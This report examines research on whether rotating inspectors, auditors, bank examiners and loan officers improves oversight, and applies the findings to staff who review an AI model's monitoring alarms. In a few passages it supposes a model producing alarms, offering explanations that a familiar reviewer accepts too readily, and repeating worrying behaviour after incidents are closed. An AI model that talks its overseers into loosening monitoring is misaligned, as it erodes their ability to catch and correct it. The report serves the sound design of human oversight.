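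The second of these figures is based on much less data. Ball and colleagues studied 4,767 inspections, of which 1,570 were repeat visits, but only 285 of those were an investigator's third visit or later.

Siemsen, also in Cutting Tool Engineering, suggests that familiarity between the managers and the investigator may allow the plant to relax its standards. If so, long contact changes how the overseen party behaves as well as how the overseer judges, perhaps because managers who have met an investigator twice have a good idea of what she checks.

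### Could returning inspectors be right to report less?

A factory or restaurant might improve between visits. The factories in Short and colleagues' study seem to have done so. Auditors found nearly one fewer violation in a second audit than in the first, and 2.8 fewer in a fourth, regardless of who carried it out. But the 4% gap remained when the researchers compared each factory with itself and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. The auditing company also said that it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it is unlikely to have been sending familiar auditors to the factories that were improving fastest.

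Improvement also doesn't explain the other two studies well. In Florida, the new inspector came after the old one, so steady improvement should have led to fewer violations on the new inspector's visit. At the device plants, repeat visits were associated with more recalls.

Returning inspectors may instead cite fewer violations because they have learned which ones to ignore. Short and colleagues describe older research on government inspectors in which beginners cite every breach because they can't yet tell which are dangerous, while experienced inspectors let harmless ones pass. On this account, the extra violations that newcomers cite are mostly trivial, and a returning inspector's shorter list is better.

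The restaurant and factory studies can't rule out nit-picking by newcomers, because both count violations without establishing which ones led to harm. The factory study has one piece of evidence against it, which is that less experienced teams reported fewer violations, although nit-picking beginners would be expected to report more. But that finding concerns experience in the job, and even an auditor with ten years' experience can be new to a particular factory.

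The device study is much more useful here. Ball and colleagues found that first-time investigators' findings predicted recalls well, so those investigators were probably not padding their reports. When investigators returned, their findings predicted recalls less well than before, though they should have predicted them better if the investigators were leaving out only trivia.

In the device study, the FDA might have sent the same investigator back to plants that already worried it, and such plants would have more recalls even if nobody's judgment had slipped. This could explain some of the rise in recall risk. It less easily explains why the investigator's findings would become less informative, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on a familiar overseer.

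The cause of the decline is still uncertain. Short and colleagues say their data can't identify it, and they don't rule out an unmeasured factor. The cause matters in practice because a checklist may be enough for an inspector whose attention has wandered, but it will do little for one who has seen the violation and doesn't want to embarrass a plant manager she likes.

### What carries over to the eighteen-month reviewer

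The eighteen-month reviewer, who has to decide whether to loosen her model's monitoring, is in a similar position to a returning inspector. If one earlier visit lowered an inspector's attention, hundreds of harmless alarms could well lower hers. Before moving her, her employer could try reminders, such as a list of ways each type of alarm might be serious.

Escalation of commitment may apply to her more directly. She made a small decision each time she cleared an alarm, and the case for loosening the monitoring depends on those decisions having been right. Schultze and colleagues' experiments suggest that she would read the arguments against loosening it but find them weaker than an outsider would. If so, having a colleague assess the evidence separately, before hearing her view, would help, and she could stay in her post.

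Participants in the laboratory experiments had only one earlier choice to defend. An overseer also has her monitoring work to defend, so we can't predict from the experiments which way she would lean.

The field studies fit the reviewer's job less well. A restaurant inspector decides where to look, and an inattentive one can miss a dirty fridge. The monitoring selects the reviewer's alarms for her, so familiarity is less likely to make her miss one than to make her accept the model's explanation too quickly. None of the inspection studies measured anything like that, because the inspectors were judging physical conditions and the researchers did not record what the managers said.

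The studies also compare one trained inspector with another. An inspector new to a particular restaurant still knows restaurants, and those in Florida carried a list of possible violations. The reviewer's replacement might know a lot about AI systems in general but have no comparable list for this one. He would probably flag more of the model's actions than she does, but that alone wouldn't show that he was the better judge. Ball and colleagues could use recalls to find out whose findings were more useful. An AI company may have very few serious incidents to check against, and may not learn of all of them if its monitoring is loose.

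The studies also offer little guidance on how long a term should be. They measure contact by the number of visits, and the FDA investigators' findings became less reliable as early as the second visit. If a reviewer's judgment declined at the same rate per inspection, it would be impaired within her first week, and a twelve-month rotation would come far too late. If the decline depends on friendships that take years to form, as they might between a financial auditor and a long-standing client, twelve months could be needlessly short.

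## What happened when financial auditors were made to rotate?

Some laws make audit firms change the partner who leads an audit, and others make companies replace the whole firm. Changing the partner is fairly cheap, and the main studies find either no effect on audit quality or a modest improvement. Changing the firm costs much more. Incoming firms may miss more problems in their first few years with a client, though they also seem to uncover some of their predecessors' mistakes.

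An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts are accurate enough for investors to rely on. The company chooses and pays the audit firm, so auditors have a financial reason to keep the client happy, in addition to any familiarity that develops over the years. A partner, one of the senior accountants who own the firm, leads each audit.

Moving an AI company's employee from one model to another resembles partner rotation, because the employer, files and most colleagues stay the same. Replacing one outside evaluation organisation with another is closer to firm rotation.

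### What the rules require

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 203 bars a firm from auditing a public company if the lead or reviewing partner has worked on that company's audit in each of the previous five financial years. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2003), then wrote detailed rules that also cover other partners and set limits of five or seven years, depending on the partner's role. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) describes the cooling-off periods that go with these limits.

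Article 17 of the European Union's Regulation 537/2014 limits how long both partners and firms can audit the same client. It applies to "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Italy limited firms long before the EU did.

| Place | Who has to leave | Longest term | Wait before returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
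| United States | Other partners closely involved in the audit | 7 years | 2 years |
| European Union | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union | The audit firm | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years |
| Italy, from 1975 | The audit firm | 9 years | 3 years |

Under the EU's generous extensions, a member state may let an audit firm stay for 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, or for 24 years if the company then appoints a second firm to share the work. In exceptional cases, a national regulator can add two more years. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that large American companies, which faced no limit, had kept the same audit firm for an average of 22 years. About a tenth had kept the same firm for more than 50 years.

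Several rotation rules include safeguards against evasion. Under guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of EU audit regulators, a firm that returns to a client after less than four years must count its earlier years toward the ten-year limit. Brazil introduced a five-year limit on firms in 1999, after accounting fraud at two banks, and also stopped individual auditors from following a client to a new firm. Without that ban, a company could change firms and keep the same auditor.

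Lawmakers have wanted rotation to increase competition among audit firms as well as make auditors more independent. EUbusiness' *Reform of the EU Statutory Audit Market* (2014) lists opening the market beyond the four dominant firms among the aims of the European reform. Spain dropped its nine-year limit in 1995, partly because officials thought it had already increased competition. The limit had existed for only six years, so no appointment made under it could have run the full nine. Spain's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether rotation made auditors more independent.

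### Why the United States stopped at partners

Congress considered firm rotation in 2002 but asked the GAO to study it first. According to Treasury & Risk, the accounting industry had lobbied heavily against rotation. The GAO reported in 2003 that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent, and advised regulators to see how well the new rules on partners worked before going further.

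In 2011 James Doty, chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reopened the question of whether to make auditors rotate. Congress had created the board in 2002 to inspect audit firms. According to Treasury & Risk, Doty complained that the board's reviews still found "examples of seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors, whose job is to be sceptical.

Supporters of rotating audit firms argued that a firm hoping to keep a client for decades has a strong reason to give in to the client over a disputed number. A fixed term limits the future income the firm can lose by refusing. Supporters also expected a firm to be more careful if it knew a competitor would soon review the same accounts.

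Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, compared rotating the audit firm with rotating only the partner in a study with two colleagues, and saw little to gain from replacing the firm as well. Others objected to the expense. The lawyer Mark Plichta warned in Foley & Lardner's *Plichta Quoted on Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firm* (2012) that companies might have to pay for the time a new auditor spends getting to know them. He thought a strong audit committee, the group of directors who hire and oversee the auditor, could improve the relationship instead.

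The opponents won. In July 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bar the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The bill didn't become law, but by early 2014 Doty was saying the board had no active project on the subject.

### What it costs to bring in a new firm

The GAO based its cost estimates on surveys answered by 74 of the 97 largest audit firms and the chief financial officers of 201 Fortune 1000 companies. Their answers suggested that a new firm's first audit would cost 21–39% more than a repeat audit of the same client. Companies would also have to search for a new firm and have their own staff explain the business to it, and audit firms would spend more on marketing. Altogether, the GAO estimated that first-year audit-related costs would be 43–128% higher than usual.

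85% of the audit firms and 92% of the companies thought the rule's costs would probably exceed its benefits. None of the respondents were neutral, and the audit firms would have lost their oldest clients under the rule. Their views on cost were also predictions, since almost none of the companies had a policy of rotating audit firms.

Even if the estimates are right, the extra cost is small for a large company. Audit fees averaged about 0.04% of operating expenses at the large companies whose reports the GAO examined, so doubling them for one year in every five or ten would add little. A failure like Enron's can cost investors billions, and the GAO also thought the extra cost had to be weighed against the harm a single failed audit can do.

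A more serious worry is that new auditors make mistakes. About 79% of the audit firms and companies believed that the risk of a failed audit is higher in an auditor's early years with a client. Of those who estimated how long an auditor needs to get to know a company well, more than 83% said two to three years or longer. If they are right, an audit firm on a five-year term like Brazil's would spend about half of it learning about the company.

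Rotation could also weaken audits near the end of a firm's term. About 59% of the audit firms said they would probably move their most knowledgeable staff to other clients then, because there would be no more business to win from the old one. Most of those firms agreed that this would make a failed audit more likely. The admission is more believable than the cost estimates because it was awkward for the firms to make, though it also helped their case against the rule.

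### Do new firms miss more or find more?

In 2004, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy tested the worry about early mistakes by comparing companies that had been cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001 with similar companies that had not been cited. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure, and they found no evidence that it was more likely when the tenure was long.

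Carcello and Nagy's result supports the opponents of firm rotation, with two reservations. The companies they studied had mostly changed auditors by choice, and a company that intends to cheat may look for an auditor who doesn't yet know its books. The study could also count only detected frauds. If a comfortable auditor helps a fraud stay hidden, some frauds under long-serving firms would be missing from the data.

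When Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, more than 1,200 public companies had to find another firm. Because these changes were forced, they avoid the problem of companies choosing whether to change auditors. The GAO counted how many Fortune 1000 companies issued restatements, which correct accounts already published, because of error or fraud. In 2002, when most changes of auditor were due to Andersen's collapse, 3.9% of the companies that changed auditors restated their accounts, compared with 1.2% of those that didn't.

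These percentages represent only eight and nine companies. For most of the restatements, the GAO couldn't tell whether the old auditor, the new one, the company or a regulator had found the error. Andersen's former clients were also under unusual scrutiny after Enron, and may have had worse accounts to begin with.

A similar pattern appears over a much longer period. PCAOB's *Data Points* covers "Big R" restatements, the most serious kind, from 2005 to 2024. On average, 29% of the companies that made one had changed auditors in the year before, while only about 11% of all companies change auditors in a given year. Those figures imply that a serious restatement was roughly three times as likely in the year after a change as at other times.

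A restatement corrects accounts that were published earlier, often under the previous auditor. A rise in restatements after a change of auditor could therefore mean that the new auditor is finding old errors, as supporters of rotation hope, rather than making new ones. The errors may also have led to the change, since a company that knows its accounts are wrong may dismiss its auditor, or the auditor may resign.

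The best evidence on compulsory firm rotation comes from Italy, which had required it for decades. In a 2015 study, Mara Cameran and colleagues found that incoming firms worked about a sixth more hours than normal in the first year and charged about a sixth less, then charged more than normal later. By their measures, the quality of companies' reported profits was lower in the first three years after a rotation than in later years. In separate work, Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that auditors were more cautious in the last three years of their nine-year maximum term than in the first six.

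On this evidence, Italian audits were weakest just after a new firm arrived and strongest shortly before it had to leave, which is a reason to avoid very short terms for firms. The evidence doesn't show that Italy would have done better without a limit, since the limit itself may have caused the extra caution at the end. During its first six years, a firm needed its client's approval every three years to be reappointed, but in its last three years it was no longer seeking reappointment because the limit ruled it out.

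Italy's securities regulator told the GAO that it viewed rotation positively, mainly because investors could see that auditors were independent. But it worried that falling fees would leave audit firms unable to audit companies properly.

### What happens when only the partner changes?

The largest study of partner rotation is *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz. The PCAOB gave them confidential data on American audits from 2008 to 2014. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. On average, Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that it improved under a new one.

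They did find that audit hours rose after a rotation while fees fell, and that both trends reversed as the new partner settled in. This suggests that the audit firms, not their clients, paid for most of the new partner's learning. The firms also prepared for the handover by "shadowing", in which the next lead partner follows the audit before taking charge.

Shadowing may help explain why a change of partner made so little difference. An incoming partner who has already followed the audit loses less time at the start, but may also have absorbed the outgoing partner's view of the client. The study also can't show how a partner would judge a client after ten or fifteen years, because lead partners had to leave after five. Its results are compatible with the rule working well, if five years is too short for serious harm to develop.

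Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found more reason for optimism in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*. American audit reports did not name the lead partner at the time, so the researchers identified partner changes from letters between companies and the SEC, which sometimes showed that a partner had received a copy. They then compared companies that had changed partners with companies that had not.

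Laurion and colleagues found no change in how often companies published misstated accounts after a new audit partner took over. But companies discovered and announced more restatements, so new partners apparently helped to find old errors even though they prevented few new ones. Companies also estimated their profits more cautiously, by setting aside more against tax benefits that they might never be able to use.

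This result is hard to reconcile with that of Gipper and colleagues, but the two samples differ. Here, partners could be identified only at companies that had corresponded with the SEC, where a new partner may have had more to find. Gipper and colleagues used PCAOB data, which covered a wider range of companies, most of which may have had little wrong.

Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used a more direct measure in their 2014 study of China, where partners must also rotate after five years. They used records of audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts and that investors normally never see. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect if a newcomer notices more. They were also more frequent in the outgoing partner's last year, before the new partner arrived.

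Adjustments are more direct evidence that an auditor challenged a client than restatements, which show only that somebody eventually found an error. But the number of adjustments also depends on how many mistakes the company made in its draft accounts. Companies have no obvious reason to make more mistakes in the year before a partner leaves, so the more likely explanation is that the partner took extra care.

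### Why the findings conflict

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so many look at accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on estimates and timing rather than cash received. Unusually high accruals may mean that an auditor let managers inflate profits, or that the business had an unusual year. Restatements are even harder to interpret, because a rise after rotation could mean either that auditors let more errors through or that they caught more old ones.

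Another problem, which Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) point out in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, is that researchers have tended to compare different clients, when the question is how one auditor's relationship with a client changes over time. Suppose a company with sound accounts keeps its auditor for thirty years, while a troubled one goes through four auditors in a decade. Long tenure will then appear to go with good audits, even if it has no effect on them. This weakens arguments against rotation that rest on comparing companies with long-standing and new auditors. It is less of a problem for studies of compulsory rotation, where the law sets the timing of the change.

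Firm rotation also loses much more knowledge than partner rotation. When a partner rotates off an audit, the firm keeps its files and most of the people who did the work. Article 17 of the EU regulation protects this continuity by requiring firms to rotate their senior staff gradually, one person at a time. When a firm rotates off, the whole team goes with it. Article 18 requires the old firm to give its successor certain reports from earlier years, but reports don't replace the chance to question the previous team. In the GAO's survey, the large audit firms generally valued access to the previous team and its papers more than doing extra checks of their own.

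The client also still pays the auditor under either kind of rotation. A change of partner leaves the audit firm with the same income to protect, whereas a change of firm limits that income. But the new firm may have ten years of fees ahead of it and good reason to begin on friendly terms. About 28% of the large audit firms in the GAO's survey thought that pressure to keep a client had at least a moderate influence on how partners handled serious accounting problems. About 18% expected it to have that much influence under firm rotation, so even the audit firms expected some improvement.

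Rotation has the same limit at an AI company, where a new reviewer paid partly in shares would have the same financial interest as the old one.

### The newcomer's fresh look and the incumbent's extra care

Rotation could improve oversight because a newcomer may notice what the last person missed or had come to tolerate. Most of the debate about auditors concerns this "fresh look", and the increase in restatements that Laurion and colleagues found is the best American evidence for it. A fresh look comes after the handover and depends on the newcomer knowing enough to recognise a problem.

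Rotation could also improve oversight before anyone leaves. An overseer who expects a successor to read the file has a reason to correct doubtful decisions while she can still do so without embarrassment. Lennox and his colleagues' result for the outgoing partner's last year suggests that expecting a review does affect behaviour, and the greater caution of Italian audit firms near the end of their nine years is consistent with this. The effect depends only on the incumbent expecting the successor to look, so it could occur even if the successor is no better at the job.

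The GAO's survey shows that this benefit could easily be lost. If a firm moves its best people elsewhere before its term ends, the remaining staff may know that a review is coming but be less able to prepare for it. The successor must also be willing to criticise. A new partner in the same firm may hesitate to expose an old mistake, since the firm could be sued over it and the person who made it may still work there. A rival firm has less reason to hold back, but some of the people the GAO interviewed feared that it would be too critical and attack reasonable judgements that the previous auditor was no longer there to explain.

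Canada tried for decades to get the benefits of a successor's review without losing so much knowledge. After the Home Bank failed in 1923, the law required two firms to audit each bank. Once the same pair had done two audits in a row, one of them had to step aside for at least two years. Many banks rotated among three firms, and the firm sitting out usually kept following the bank's affairs so that it could return well informed. Canadian officials believed that changing auditors regularly stopped problems from festering after a bad decision.

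Two banks in Alberta failed in 1985 despite this arrangement. A government inquiry found that the official bank supervisor had relied heavily on the auditors, and recommended that the supervisor examine the quality of banks' loans itself. The failures show that a supervisor can become too confident when several other people are already checking, though they don't show that rotation made the audits worse. Canada dropped the requirement in 1991, when many people argued that it cost more than it was worth.

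A replacement for the eighteen-month reviewer might see something in the alarms that she has stopped noticing. If she had known from her first day that someone would later recheck a sample of the alarms she cleared, she might also have pressed the model harder for explanations and written down her doubts as she went. A sudden recusal would come too late to change how she worked.

Her company might be able to get a fresh look at her work without moving her. In 2003 the GAO suggested that the PCAOB's inspections could provide a fresh look at a company's accounts while the auditor stayed in place. An AI company could likewise have someone outside the reviewer's team regularly recheck her past decisions. She would have to know about the checks in advance, and the person doing them would need to be free to tell her managers if she had been wrong.

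## What has rotation done among bank examiners and other resident inspectors?

US bank regulators usually move the lead supervisor of a large bank after five years, so that the supervisor doesn't grow too close to the bank. Official reviews have found supervisors too deferential to banks, but didn't measure whether rotation made any difference. The best evidence that rotation can make a difference comes from a commercial bank, where loan officers reported more bad news about their borrowers when a scheduled rotation was near.

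Staff assigned to one AI system have more in common with bank examiners than with auditors. A company can choose and replace its auditor, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A large bank's examiners also monitor it all year, often from desks in its building. At least one AI company has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to resident bank examiners.

### How resident examination works

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, the Federal Reserve covers bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers most of the rest. Examiners usually visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months to inspect the whole business. Large banks instead have a dedicated team of examiners that works all year, according to *Bank Supervision* (2024), a review by the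 Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog.

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) reported that the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank. An examiner-in-charge runs each bank's team, and team leads handle particular areas of risk, such as lending or capital markets. The examiners meet the bank's managers, read its internal reports and carry out several targeted examinations a year, each on one product or risk. They send their conclusions to the bank in letters and rate its overall condition from 1 (best) to 5.

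When the OCC's examiners find a significant problem, they can issue a "Matter Requiring Attention", which tells the bank's board to correct it. If the bank doesn't, the agency may take enforcement action, such as a public order or a fine. The agency's staff have to judge how serious the problem is and whether to believe the bank's promise to fix it. An AI company's overseers make a similar judgement when they decide whether to close an incident.

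### Who has to rotate, and who doesn't

The GAO's reviews give these terms for staff who supervise large banks:

| Agency | Role | Longest term |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | Examiner-in-charge | 5 years, then a different bank |
| OCC | Team lead | 10 years, then a different post, possibly at the same bank |
| Federal Reserve | Head of a bank's supervisory team | Generally 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge | 5 years |
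| FDIC | Case manager | No limit |

The OCC announced its five-year schedule in 2014, after critics attacked it for missing problems such as JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading losses. Federal Financial Analytics' *OCC to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks* quotes the agency's head, Thomas Curry, who wanted "a fresh and broader perspective" on each bank.

The announcement referred to examiners working inside banks, but by August 2018 the rule applied only to managers responsible for day-to-day supervisory decisions, who made up 23.2% of the OCC's large-bank staff. A union agreement excluded the rest. Even a team lead could spend ten years on a bank's credit risk and another ten on the same bank's asset management.

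The OCC's rule therefore applies to the people who make the decisions but not to most of those who collect the evidence. An AI company that rotated only its senior safety staff would leave the same gap.

The FDIC and the GAO have been arguing about whether to rotate the FDIC's case managers, who review examiners' reports and coordinate all communication with the bank, usually from a regional office. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating those responsible for its largest and most complex banks. Examiners for two banks had described case managers behaving in a biased way, including holding informal meetings with bankers that may have been inappropriate.

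The FDIC disagreed, replying that case managers themselves guard against capture because they check the work of examiners who spend much more time at the bank. That is a reasonable argument for having case managers, but not for letting one person hold the post indefinitely. Even a reviewer who never visits a bank can come to share its managers' views after years of handling their correspondence. In June 2026 GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), addressed to the FDIC's chairman, listed the recommendation as still open.

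### The one-year ban on joining the bank

Rotation doesn't stop an examiner from going to work for the bank, so a federal law, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), sets a cooling-off period. Anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months in their last year of government service may not take paid work from that bank, or from the company that owns it, for one year after leaving. Violators can be fined up to $250,000 and barred from the bank for up to five years.

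Junior examiners fall outside the ban. The OCC instead has departing staff fill out a questionnaire about their new jobs. If they recently examined the bank that is hiring them, the OCC is supposed to recheck their work for signs of bias. The GAO looked at 86 of these questionnaires from 2015 to 2017. In three cases, the employee had worked on matters involving the new employer within the past year, but the OCC did not recheck the work. One examiner had joined a bank seven months after helping to review it.

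GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve didn't systematically collect the employment data it needed to enforce its own policies on staff moving to and from banks.

### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former investment banker, to find out what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked through the summer with eight senior New York Fed officials and wrote a confidential report, which a commission investigating the crisis later made public.

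The report found that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks", looked less hard for problems and pursued them less forcefully. In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), Beim told a Senate subcommittee that this was a "weak form" of capture, in which a regulator has rules the industry dislikes but doesn't enforce them strictly. He had found no evidence that the New York Fed was putting the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

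Beim gave several reasons for this timidity. Officials wanted to get on with their superiors, which generally meant agreeing with them. He believed all bright mid-career regulators had some hope of a better-paid job at a bank. Regulators also needed bankers to explain what the banks were doing. In 1979, when Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, he began to offer swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. About a year later a team from the New York Fed asked him to explain them. He spent several hours doing so, but the team left with only an elementary understanding.

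A regulator can demand data from a bank, but Beim thought it needed a friendly working relationship to get the bank to explain what the data meant. In NPR's *Former Fed Bank Examiner Says Secret Tapes Show Fed Leniency*, the journalist Jake Bernstein said that the friendliness examiners need to get information can "slide to deference".

Rotation would do little about any of these causes. The new examiner would have the same superiors and could hope for the same job. He or she would also know less about the bank than the old examiner, and so might depend even more on its goodwill. Beim mainly asked Congress for a longer cooling-off period, which would bar all regulators from working in the industry they had regulated until three years after they left government.

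However, the evidence that job prospects make supervisors lenient is weaker than Beim's confidence suggests. He inferred the motive from what regulators stood to gain. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied state-chartered American banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn, on a schedule the bank doesn't control. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for industry jobs. The gap had more to do with how much weight each group gave to the local economy, and to some extent with resources.

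That study is also some of the best evidence on what changing examiners can do. The same bank looked worse when a different agency examined it, and leniency by state supervisors was associated with costly outcomes such as more bank failures. But the supervisors had different employers as well as different familiarity with the bank, so the result supports bringing in someone from another organisation more than it supports moving a colleague from the next team.

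### Carmen Segarra's recordings

After Beim's report, the New York Fed hired a group of expert examiners. One of them was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience of helping banks follow the rules. The Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in November 2011 and fired her after seven months. According to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*, she sued, claiming that her managers had punished her for refusing to back down from a negative finding about Goldman. A judge dismissed the case without deciding whether she was right, because the facts didn't fit the law she had sued under.

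ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* reported that Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of audio at work. In recordings featured in This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, the most senior Fed official stationed at Goldman calls one of its deals "legal but shady", and a supervisor tells Segarra how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed. Goldman said her concerns were off base, and the New York Fed rejected her allegations.

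The recordings cover one team at one bank, and Segarra chose when to record, so they can't show how common such deference was. They are still relevant to rotation because Segarra was the kind of newcomer it is meant to supply. She had expertise and no history with Goldman, and she reached a harsher view of the bank than her managers would accept. Bringing in newcomers is of little use if they can't get their findings past the people who were already there.

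The Fed has since tried to make disagreement easier. Its teams now hold "vetting" meetings, where examiners, managers and specialists discuss findings and record differing views. In 2017 the GAO found that practice still varied. At the New York Fed, some managers encouraged open discussion, while others wouldn't let their staff talk to the bank unless the manager was there.

### Desks inside the bank

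Regulators have also tried moving examiners out of the bank's building. In 2013 Jonathan Fiechter, a former OCC official, led a review of the agency with regulators from Australia, Canada and Singapore. The reviewers warned that resident examiners could "get stale" and grow too familiar with middle managers, and recommended moving the examiners to shared offices where practicable. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* reports that Fiechter hoped this would stop supervisors from becoming isolated and make them treat banks more consistently. The OCC's summary (2013) also proposed that specialists work on several banks for shorter periods.

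Moving examiners off bank premises would keep their knowledge of the bank while reducing casual contact with its staff. The OCC began to make this change, but in 2017 its new head, Joseph Otting, cancelled it as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. The Federal Reserve, meanwhile, was moving more of its staff off site. Neither agency seems to have compared the judgements of examiners who moved with those of examiners who stayed on site.

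At the OCC, the office responsible for tracking such risks didn't formally analyse Otting's decision. The GAO found that this office assessed the risk of capture using only the tone of press coverage and whether examiners were rotating on time. The OCC considered the risk "actively managed", largely because it monitored rotation. But punctual rotation doesn't show whether examiners had become too lenient before they left, or whether their successors were any stricter.

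The GAO recommended that the OCC keep drafts of key documents and record the internal discussions that led to important decisions. OCC policy required teams to delete the drafts, and they didn't have to record the discussions. If a manager had softened an examiner's criticism of a bank, nobody could later have seen the change. The OCC disagreed with both recommendations, arguing that several layers of review already controlled the risk and that writing up discussions would take time away from examining banks.

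A successor at an AI company would have the same difficulty if the drafts explaining why a predecessor closed an incident had been lost. Rotation works well only when records are kept, and those records would be useful even without rotation.

### What the 2023 bank failures say about continuity

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both failed in March 2023. The official reviews mainly blamed the banks' managers, but they also criticised supervisors for acting too slowly. Both cases involved changes or shortages of supervisory staff.

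In 2021, after Silicon Valley Bank had grown past $100 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve moved it into a different supervision programme and a largely new team took over. Within a year the team had found serious weaknesses in how the bank planned to meet sudden withdrawals. It lowered the bank's ratings in August 2022, but the bank failed seven months later without having faced an enforcement action. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led its review of the bank and described a culture in which supervisors sought consensus and kept gathering evidence when they should have acted. Beim had found a similar culture in New York fourteen years earlier.

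The change of team doesn't fully explain the lack of enforcement, because the GAO found that supervisors had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 and had taken no enforcement action then either. The new supervisors had to learn about a bank that was growing very fast, but the old team had years of experience with Silicon Valley Bank and didn't force it to change. The new team took a harsher view, as supporters of rotation would expect, but too late to matter. The change also differed from ordinary rotation in that the Fed replaced most of the team at once, and did so because of the bank's size.

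The GAO's explanation is about the standards examiners could apply and has little to do with who was on the team. The Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for how the banks it supervised should manage risk, so examiners who criticised a bank's management could cite only guidance. The OCC did have such standards, and its examiners told the GAO that these made it easier to escalate concerns.

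The FDIC's review found that the agency hadn't been able to adequately staff the team dedicated to supervising Signature Bank between 2017 and 2023, and that the team finished some planned examinations late or not at all. From 2020, about 40% of the posts for supervising large banks in the FDIC's New York region were empty or filled by temporary staff.

A rotation rule is hard to operate when an agency can't fill its posts. Moving an experienced examiner out after five years may leave nobody in the job, which is worse than keeping an examiner who likes the bank too much. An AI company with only a few people who understand a particular monitoring system would face the same problem, and would need to train replacements before setting a date for anyone to rotate out.

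Under a policy change the FDIC made in August 2023, examiners must consider escalating any problem a bank hasn't corrected by the next examination cycle. Anyone who decides against escalating must justify the decision in writing to regional managers. By June 2026 the agency had also adopted the GAO's recommendation that managers consult the examination team before making substantive changes to the team's findings at large banks.

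These measures limit what an attached overseer can do but leave the overseer in place. An examiner who keeps giving a bank another chance has to explain why each time to someone who may be less patient. An AI company could apply the same rule when a type of worrying behaviour recurs after an overseer has closed an incident. A busy manager may accept a well-worded excuse, so the rule works best if someone also checks the excuses later.

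### Seven years at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its resident inspectors stay at the same nuclear power plant for up to seven years. It set this limit to keep them objective, the same reason bank regulators chose five years. The NRC normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each plant, where they have their own office and can go almost anywhere without notice. The plant's operator is not allowed to warn its workers that an inspector is coming.

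The NRC's limit used to be five years too. A longer limit has practical advantages. Reactors differ in design and history, so an inspector takes time to learn what is normal at a particular plant. Many plants are also far apart, so an inspector often has to move house when an assignment ends, while a bank examiner in New York can often change banks without moving. The prospect of moving may put good candidates off the job.

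Neither the five-year nor the seven-year limit is based on measurements of when judgement starts to decline, and the medical device study suggests that it could decline much sooner. The NRC also sends specialist inspectors from its regional offices to each plant, so it doesn't rely on its limit alone.

AI overseers could move between models without relocating, which removes one reason for long assignments. Long assignments may also be less useful to them, because a company can replace a model within a year or two. For the same reason, a seven-year limit would hardly ever apply to work on a single model, though it might apply to work on one family of models or with one company.

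### The loan officers who expected a successor

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, measured whether people report differently when they expect to be replaced, which the official reviews did not. They used the internal records of a multinational bank in Argentina that lent to small and medium-sized companies. Each loan officer managed the bank's relationship with a group of borrowers and rated how likely each was to repay. The bank used these ratings to decide how much to lend.

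The bank's rules called for an officer to hand a borrower over to a colleague after three years. Managers didn't always keep to the schedule, and they might have moved some officers because a borrower was in trouble, so comparing ratings before and after actual handovers could have been misleading. The researchers looked instead at the time when the three-year rule made a handover likely, which depended on how long the officer had managed the borrower and not on how the borrower was doing.

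As rotation approached, loan officers gave their borrowers worse ratings, and the ratings predicted more accurately which borrowers would fail to repay. Marking everyone down for self-protection wouldn't have made the ratings more accurate, so the officers seem to have known about some problems and kept them quiet. The bank's lending also followed the ratings more closely when rotation was near.

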